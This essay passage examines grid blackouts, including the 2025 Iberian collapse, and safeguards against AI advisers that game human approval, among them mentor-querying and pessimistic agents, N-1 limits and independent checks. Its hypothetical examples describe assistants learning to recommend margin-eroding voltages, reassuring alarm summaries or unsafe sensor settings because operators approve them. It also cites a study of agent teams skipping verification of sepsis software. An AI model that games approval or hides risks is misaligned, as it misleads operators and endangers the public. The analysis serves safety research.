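A failure on a power grid can black out a country in less than two minutes, whereas a mistake in a growing epidemic gets worse over days. Nobody can ask for advice and act on it that quickly, so the advice that matters comes earlier, when people decide how close to its limits the grid should run. Grids also have equipment that limits the harm from a mistake before anyone notices it. In some ways, this makes them the best case for the argument that errors can be corrected.

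### How a failure spreads

Electricity takes every available path, so when a line fails, the power it carried moves immediately to other lines. Suppose two lines that can each carry 1,000 MW share a load of 1,200 MW. Each is 60% loaded, but if one fails, the other has to carry 20% more than its limit. A protective relay disconnects equipment when a measurement passes a set threshold. It switches off the second line before it overheats, and the load moves to lines further away.

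Part of the Czech Republic lost power this way in July 2025. According to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, a broken wire disabled a 400 kV line, and an unexpected fall in generation overloaded others within minutes. A 220 kV line disconnected, and then the area's two remaining connections tripped, isolating it from the grid. The area had too little generation of its own, and automatic cuts to customers' supply couldn't prevent a blackout.

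Excess voltage can spread in a similar way. Grid operators control voltage through reactive power, a back-and-forth flow of energy that does no useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, so if a generator that was absorbing it disconnects, the voltage rises and may cause the next generator to disconnect.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost electricity. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

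Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* follows the panel's account of the day. Shortly after noon, power on the European grid twice began to swing between regions. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines within Spain, but this left the lines more lightly loaded, which raises voltage. They had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because voltage was too low during the swings. By 12:32 the grid seemed to have settled.

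| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW, mostly solar, disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | A further 928 MW of wind and solar starts to disconnect across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
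| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the whole system collapses |

The panel found a combination of causes. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, so when output fell, they absorbed less when the grid needed them to absorb more. Several large conventional plants also gave less voltage support than the rules required. Only about 58% of the shunt reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff had to connect the rest by hand but did not have enough time.

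The safety margin was also very small. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the protection too sensitively. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Cutting off customers doesn't fix excess voltage and can add to it, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

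Engineers restored power partly with plants that can start without outside electricity and partly with electricity imported from France and Morocco. Several attempts to restart regions in isolation failed. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 and Spain's transmission system at about 04:00.

### Controllers and assistants

None of this involved approval gaming, and much of the AI that engineers are developing for grids isn't exposed to it. A controller that learns from measured or simulated voltages, like the software that classifies missile tracks, isn't trained on a judge's approval. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) describes one such system, in which a language model reviews the controller's low-scoring moves and proposes alternatives to improve both reward and safety.

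Even a language model trained on preferences can avoid learning to game human approval if the preferences don't come from people. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) trained a model to advise utilities that have switched off lines to prevent wildfires. The model suggests which other lines to switch off so that fewer customers lose power. It first learned to imitate an optimisation program, then learned from 440 pairs of plans that a simulator had ranked by voltage. On a standard test grid with 118 nodes, the original model's plans failed a full power-flow calculation in half the scenarios. Training reduced this to less than 10%.

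A physical score can still reward the wrong thing. Chehade and Zhu's voltage penalty was in effect

Σ | Vᵢ − 1 |,

where Vᵢ is the voltage at node i divided by its intended value. A plan that leaves all 118 nodes 1% too high scores 1.18. A plan that leaves one node 12% too high and the rest perfect scores 0.12 and so ranks far better, although the first plan is probably harmless and the second might trip equipment. But engineers can find this fault by reading the formula and can fix it by penalising large deviations more heavily. Nobody can read a rater's blind spots in the same way.

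Approval matters more for assistants that summarise or recommend while an operator decides. The US-based Electric Power Research Institute offers a tool called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about alarms, picks out the critical ones and writes summaries for control rooms (EPRI, 2026). ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, expects machine-learning tools to give operators recommendations for faster decisions "during critical moments" (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). Neither source reports approval gaming, but general-purpose language models have usually learned from human preferences before anyone adapts them to a control room, and a supplier might train them further on operators' ratings.

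Operators get far more alarms than they want, so they would probably give high ratings to short, calm summaries. Before the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without warning the operators. For more than an hour they took the lack of alarms as a sign that all was well, while three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Staff at neighbouring companies phoned about signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their screens. About 50 million people lost power that afternoon. A summary that left out the first line failure could have misled the operators in the same way, even if the alarm software had been working.

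### A margin that nobody sees

An assistant could also weaken a grid gradually by recommending settings that look economical. For a given amount of power, the energy lost as heat in a line falls with the square of the voltage, so raising the voltage from 410 to 430 kV cuts these losses by about 9%. If generators disconnect at 440 kV, the increase also reduces the safety margin from 30 kV to 10 kV.

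Suppose the assistant recommends 430 kV each morning. The operator sees a saving and a voltage within the legal limit, and approves. If a disturbance that needs more than 10 kV of margin occurs once every five years, operators may approve the recommendation more than 1,800 times before they need the margin. Training on those approvals would teach the model that 430 kV is a good setting. An assistant that recommended 410 kV would look wasteful on nearly all of those days.

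The example is invented, but people run grids too close to the voltage limit even without AI. ENTSO-E (2026) traced a blackout in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025 to operation above the 420 kV limit, which tripped every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks.

Software can check some margins before an operator approves anything. In the example with two lines, a standard calculation would show that 1,200 MW is too much if one line fails. This is a great advantage over advice about an opponent's intentions, which no simulator can check. But the check can be wrong if its data or assumptions are. A simulation that assumed every Spanish generator followed the rules would have missed the plants that disconnected too early, and operators couldn't monitor most rooftop solar panels.

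### What people can stop, notice and restore

People could do almost nothing once the voltage started to rise in Spain, because more than 2.5 GW of generation was lost in about 78 seconds. They had much longer beforehand to correct the rules and settings that made the grid fragile, so an error in advice about those settings could still be fixed until a disturbance exposed it.

Whether anyone notices in time depends partly on what counts as a warning. According to a section of the panel's report reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), Spanish voltage stayed more than 10% too high for 16 seconds. The official criteria record a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so by that measure none occurred before the collapse. The earlier swings didn't violate any criterion either. There had been other signs, however. EPRI observes that high voltage was a persistent problem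 in Spain, repeatedly exceeding limits and disconnecting both generators and customers. The panel now recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection, even on days when nothing else goes wrong.

Engineers can usually restore electricity within a day, so most blackouts are not catastrophes in the sense used here. But some of the harm is permanent: researchers estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City alone. If a surge destroys large transformers, replacing them can take a year or more because manufacturers build them to order.

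Failures at dams and chemical plants can be worse. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Managers had shut down the refrigeration meant to keep the stored chemical cool, and a flare tower that could have burned off escaping gas was out of service. Shutting down refrigeration that seems to do nothing saves money, so it might win approval.

### Limits that don't depend on approval

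Engineers try to keep one mistake from causing that much harm, whoever makes it. Protective relays respond to measurements within a fraction of a second, without an operator. In Spain they helped spread the blackout, but they also protected the equipment that engineers needed to restore power that night. A well-set relay prevents irreversible losses, such as a burnt-out transformer, even if that causes a reversible one, such as a few hours without electricity.

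An interlock blocks an action while conditions are unsafe. For example, it might stop a pump once a tank is full, even if an operator has approved a recommendation to keep pumping.

Operators of large grids also follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the system to keep working after the loss of any single component. In the example with two lines, it limits the load to 1,000 MW. The criterion closely resembles Christiano's limit ρ on the stakes of one decision, which assumes that later decisions are good. Losing one line does little harm if operators restore the margin before they lose another. But Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, concluded that the events of 28 April far exceeded the N-1 criterion.

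Automatic separation limits how far a failure can spread. heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* credits it with keeping the power on in the rest of Europe, which also allowed France to help restart Spain's grid.

People can fall back on manual control if they still know how to use it. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. OpenAI needed about five days to withdraw its sycophantic model completely. During a similar wait, an infrastructure company could return to conventional automation instead of running everything by hand, but only if it had kept that automation working.

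### Guidance for operators

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries, published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

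The agencies advise companies to keep a person involved in critical actions, set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and make sure every AI-enabled process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They advise suppliers to tell customers about any signs that a model may give improper advice. They also note that language models are typically used in business networks, while other kinds of machine learning work closer to the equipment, so the exposure to approval gaming may still be small.

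Some of this advice would help against approval gaming, though the agencies wrote it with other faults in mind. They suggest training staff to check AI output against independent evidence, such as vibration sensors, their own senses or voltage readings, which stay the same however persuasive the AI's summary is. Their suggestion that operators ask the AI for clear explanations is weaker, because training on approval can make explanations more convincing without making them more accurate. The agencies call it an open question whether explanation tools are adequate for these environments.

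Keeping a person involved also helps less if disagreeing takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. A control room could make rejecting a recommendation as quick as accepting it, but checking whether it is wrong would still take time.

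The guidance is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas and water supply, including human oversight that accounts for automation bias. An assistant that only drafts recommendations may fall outside that definition. In the United States, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that an industry group, the OT Cyber Coalition, asked CISA in October for a binding directive on federal agencies' operational technology, after cyberattacks on hundreds of water systems. In November, the coalition published 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. Both documents are mainly about attackers, not bad advice from a company's own assistant.

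### When the limits fail together

The N-1 criterion protects against the loss of one component, but an assistant that gives the same bad advice to many sites could cause many losses at once. Suppose ten power plants each have a 1% chance of disconnecting during a disturbance. If they fail independently, three or more will disconnect in about one of every 8,800 disturbances. If they share a faulty setting that makes them disconnect together, all ten will disconnect in about one of every 100.

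Spain's grid already had shared weaknesses of this kind. Many renewable plants followed the same rule for reactive power, and some conventional plants seem to have kept their manufacturers' default settings instead of adjusting them to the grid code. Data from two makers of solar inverters showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the voltage rose. A widely used assistant could lead companies to adopt similar settings even if each believed it had chosen its own. If it also advised neighbouring countries, they might be unable to help each other restart their grids.

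A greater danger is that companies ask an assistant about the protection itself. A plant manager tired of unnecessary shutdowns would probably like a recommendation to raise a relay's threshold or lengthen its delay. The shutdowns would stop and the advice would look successful, but the relay might act too late in a real emergency. Advice that looks cautious can also be wrong. A low threshold protects one plant's equipment, but in Spain such settings disconnected generators when the grid most needed them.

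The Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri had gauges and backup sensors to stop the pumps before its upper reservoir overflowed. By December 2005, the gauges had come loose and were reading too low, and the backup sensors were set higher than the lowest point of the reservoir wall. On 14 December, the pumps kept running until water spilled over the wall and the reservoir burst. The flood swept away the home of a park superintendent, whose family survived. No AI was involved, but an AI assistant rewarded for preventing unnecessary pump shutdowns could have recommended the same sensor height, and operators would have noticed no problem until the reservoir was full.

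## Safeguards that do not depend on correcting errors afterwards

When one error is enough to cause a catastrophe, a safeguard has to work before anyone acts on the error. At Taum Sauk, resetting the sensors once water was running over the wall could have protected only a future reservoir. Learning theorists have closely studied one safeguard that works in advance, in which a learner can ask a mentor what to do before it acts.

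### Learning with a mentor

Plaut and colleagues model an agent that faces a series of situations and in each round either acts or asks for help. The agent tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. With a 99.99% chance in each of 10,000 rounds, that product is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires a chance of about 99.9999% per round.

The agent never observes how likely a disaster was, because people can see only whether one happened. It learns only from the mentor's answers. As the number of rounds grows, its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and it should need to ask for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

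This requires answers to carry over between similar situations. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, and m(x) the mentor's choice there. The assumption is that, for some constant L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Doing what the mentor did in a similar case is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do now. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries much the same risk as a 3.1 mm spot.

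Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into sections, so that the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess between two actions in about 900,000 rounds, and about half its guesses are wrong. If L is 1, a wrong guess causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000 on average, so the agent's chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

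The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy, or way of choosing actions, is simple enough to learn from examples. The policy must belong to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension or VC dimension, which both measure how complicated the patterns in a class can be. For VC dimension, the situations must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't pick each one exactly. The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies, lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor, and usually follows one drawn from the list. It queries the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever the situation is far from every recorded case in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take.

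In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to environments with irreversible changes, where the agent must also earn a reward. They compare what the agent and the mentor each earn on their own paths from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into the Hell of "Heaven or Hell" gets no credit for doing its best there. The agent's average shortfall still goes to zero, but it may need an enormous number of questions. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over T rounds grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound falls to 10% of rounds after 10,000 rounds with n = 1, but only after 10²² rounds with n = 10. They say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that a set of earlier examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

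### Pessimistic agents

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a guarantee for an agent that can let an adviser take individual actions. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the adviser. It acts alone only if the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. The adviser can be mediocre but must never enter a trap, a state that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve. As long as the adviser sometimes chooses the best action, the agent can eventually do better than the adviser.

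Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the finite list. Their agent considers the most probable world models that together cover, say, 95% of its belief, and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them. If it is pessimistic enough, the agent will very probably never cause a given kind of event unless the mentor has already caused one.

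In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get a similar guarantee more simply. Real rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that they could drop to −L. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little reason to try a novel scheme that could lose far more than it could gain. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the takeover, since 1 − 1,000 × 0.002 = −1. The agent can't tell good novel schemes from bad ones, so it also passes up some harmless improvements.

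No computer can run this agent exactly, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is also intractable. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) analyzes the effect of replacing the exact predictor with a learned one. If the learned predictor's error is at most b, raising the threshold by (L + 1)b ensures that the agent still defers whenever the exact version would. But with L = 999 and b = 0.2%, the threshold rises from −1 to 1, the highest possible value, and the agent defers every time. A more cautious agent therefore needs more accurate predictions before it can act alone.

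### Why instruction is safer than approval

Most of these guarantees are only as good as the mentor. If the mentor has a 70% chance of avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues' result guarantees only that the agent's chance will be close to 70%. A president who is sure the neighbouring state is bluffing would tell the agent to call the bluff, and the agent would learn to do so. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can serve as a mentor who is almost always safe.

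A mentor has an easier job than a rater. Cohen and Hutter point out that people may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if we could trust them never to take such actions themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise require the mentor only to know a safe action, not to recognise every catastrophic one.

This difference matters for approval gaming because a mentor, unlike a rater, says what to do without judging a proposal, so the model has nothing to make persuasive. In the airline example, the engineer would read the inspection records and decide whether to release the aircraft without seeing the tidy draft that treats a missing measurement as normal.

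However, the mentor has to see the original evidence. If the model summarises the records first, its summary can hide the missing measurement from a mentor as easily as from an approver. So the engineer must read all sixty pages, the work the airline wanted the model to save. The theory counts questions but barely accounts for how long each one takes to answer.

A model that can ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues relies on a perfect measure of how far a new situation is from earlier ones, and they describe reliable detection of unfamiliar cases as a major open problem. A model trained on users' ratings would probably learn to ask less, because most questions turn out to be unnecessary and busy users find them annoying. A developer could leave the decision to separate software that never learns from ratings, but that software could still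 miss an unfamiliar case that looks familiar, such as the 1979 test scenario that looked like a real attack.

### Judgement before advice

An organisation can use part of this idea without a new algorithm by having officials record their own judgement, with reasons, before they see the model's. Seeing the model's advice first can make their decisions worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy below what they achieved without advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. If the radiologists had written down their own ratings first, they would at least have had to notice when they changed them.

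*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether doctors do better if they answer before seeing an AI's analysis, and found no gain in average accuracy. The study gave 70 doctors written cases based on real patients and a version of GPT-4 customised for diagnosis. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, which is not a significant difference. The average without AI was 75%. Doctors who saw the analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

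After doctors saw the model's analysis, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers could find those 12 only because they had the doctors' first answers. A hospital that kept only final decisions would see a better average but couldn't tell which patients the advice had harmed.

The trial also showed that a doctor's answers can influence the model's judgement. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the model together with the case. The model was told to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 29 such cases, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen any doctor's answers. This was a small exploratory comparison, but the gap is large. Software should therefore withhold the official's view until the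 model has finished its analysis, because telling the model to ignore that view isn't enough.

Recording a judgement takes time, and people who know that an answer is coming may write down anything. This also can't help when the official has no basis for a judgement.

### Smaller steps and imposed delay

Splitting a decision into reversible steps replaces one high-ρ choice with several low-ρ ones, where ρ is Christiano's measure of how much harm a single output can do. A health ministry that accepts a model's advice to use a new drug could treat 100 patients, then 10,000, and then everybody. If the drug seriously harms one patient in 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 100 will show it. If it harms one in 100,000, the chance is less than 10% even among the 10,000. Neither step would detect harm that takes years to appear. Some decisions, such as launching a missile,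 can't be divided. Small steps can also build commitment, because each one makes stopping more embarrassing and the next recommendation to continue more welcome.

Delay helps when better information is on its way. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the development of wild land to show that a positive expected benefit isn't enough to justify an irreversible decision. Acting now gives up the chance to use what people will learn later, and that chance has value.

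Suppose that flooding a valley for a dam has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Building now has an expected value of 20. Waiting a year costs 10, but if the government then learns which outcome to expect, it builds only if the outcome is good, and the expected value is 60 − 10 = 50. If the new information is right only 80% of the time, the expected value of waiting is still 30. But if the only new information is another report from a model whose reports always favor the government's plan, the government builds regardless, and the expected value is 10, which is less than if it had built immediately.

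A rule requiring a 24-hour wait before anyone carries out an irreversible order does little unless somebody uses the time to consult an independent source. Such rules also need exceptions for emergencies, and impatient officials may reward a model for calling their case an emergency.

### Outcomes and slower judges

Developers can weaken the incentive to please by changing what they train on. The aircraft developer could score each recommendation by what mechanics find when they next open the wing, instead of asking a rater which draft looks better. A persuasive draft that called a cracked wing sound would then score badly.

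Training on outcomes instead of ratings leaves fewer errors in the model, but outcomes arrive late, so the remaining errors recur for longer before anyone can retrain it. If the model makes 1,000 recommendations a week and results take six months, the latency k rises from 1,000 decisions with weekly ratings to 26,000. Training on old aircraft records avoids the wait because the results of later inspections are already on file, but an unprecedented crisis has no such records. Outcomes can also be misleading when they depend on the advice, as when successful restrictions make an epidemic look mild.

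When outcome data is missing, developers can instead use slower, better-informed judges. A judge who spends two hours with the full records will catch far more than one who spends five minutes with two drafts, but the developer gets only one such judgement for the price of 24 quick ones. The slower judgement is still a form of approval, so it reduces gaming only as far as the judge can see what earlier raters missed.

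### Checks that fail separately

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. If two checkers each miss a share p of errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two checkers each miss 5% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss about one error in 400. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 between their misses raises that to about one in 60.

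Checks are more likely to fail independently when they use different evidence. One reviewer might read the model's recommendation while another inspects the wing without having seen the recommendation. The second reviewer has to start from scratch, so managers will be tempted to save time by giving both reviewers the same summary.

Companies may prefer to have AI agents check each other, which is much cheaper. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested how well this works in teams of copies of one Claude model. In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents had to build software that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treating 27 of the 100 test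 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the others at $500 each costs $1,445 on average.

The same models put much more weight on catching sepsis when they worked alone. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so a model's result on one task was a poor predictor of its result on the other.

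Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when several could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they had discovered it. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap across models from 24 points to 4.

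Adding reviewers didn't reliably close the safety gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file. These agents weren't trying to please a human approver, and the study covers only Claude models. But it shows that an extra reviewer is a weak safeguard if no one is specifically responsible for catching the problem.

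Naming one responsible agent doesn't make its judgement independent. A safety lead that runs on the same model as the rest of its team may share their blind spots, so an organisation needs both clear responsibility and a check based on different evidence.

### Keeping models out

An organisation can also exclude a model from some decisions. This keeps the model's errors out of those decisions, but it also means the model can't catch errors made by others. The case for exclusion is strongest when nobody can independently check the model's advice and the harm would be irreversible by the time anyone noticed a mistake.

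The organisation can exclude models from specific tasks rather than from a whole field. An airline could let a model search the records for missing measurements but not recommend release. If the model lists a measurement that isn't missing, the engineer loses a minute. But the engineer must not treat an empty list as proof that the records are complete, because the search would then serve as a recommendation to release. Exclusion also fails if staff use a model informally, as Shanahan fears analysts may do in work that feeds into nuclear assessments.

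### When waiting is also dangerous

Nearly all these safeguards assume that there is a safe fallback, such as asking, waiting or leaving things as they are, but sometimes there isn't. When infections double every three days, a week spent consulting a mentor leads to more deaths. Kosoy assumes that the adviser always has a safe action available, which may not be true when every choice could lead to disaster. Plaut and colleagues can still compare the agent with its mentor in that case, but an agent that matches a mentor who is likely to fail is likely to fail too.

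The AI then has to be compared with the human decision it would replace. Suppose operators at old dams must decide on stormy nights whether to open the gates. A release kills five people downstream on average, and a burst dam kills 1,000. In 1,000 such nights, 100 dams would burst if the gates stayed shut. Operators working alone miss 10 of these and open the gates needlessly on 90 other nights. With a model's advice, they miss 4 and open the gates needlessly on 135 nights. The expected deaths are 10,900 without the model and 5,155 with it, so excluding the model because it sometimes errs catastrophically would more than double the deaths.

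The model's advantage disappears if six more missed dams went uncounted in its tests. Approval gaming could distort the comparison this way, because judges who scored the tests by how sensible the advice sounded might well overlook that many. Testing on scripted storms whose outcomes the designers fix beforehand would be fairer. It would also take far fewer trials than establishing an absolute guarantee, because a few hundred scripted threats, handled with and without the model, would usually be enough to tell a 10% miss rate from a 4% one.

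This comparison won't always favour keeping a person in charge. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, though the difference wasn't significant. The trial used written cases with the evidence already collected, and handling a real patient or a real storm involves more than that. An average can also hide the risk that operators who all rely on the same model will lose their dams in the same storm.

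An automatic safeguard may be better than relying on either the person or the model. Engineers can decide calmly and in advance what should happen if nobody responds in time, as they do with protective relays on a power grid. At a dam, a gate could open by itself at a set water level, whatever the model has advised.
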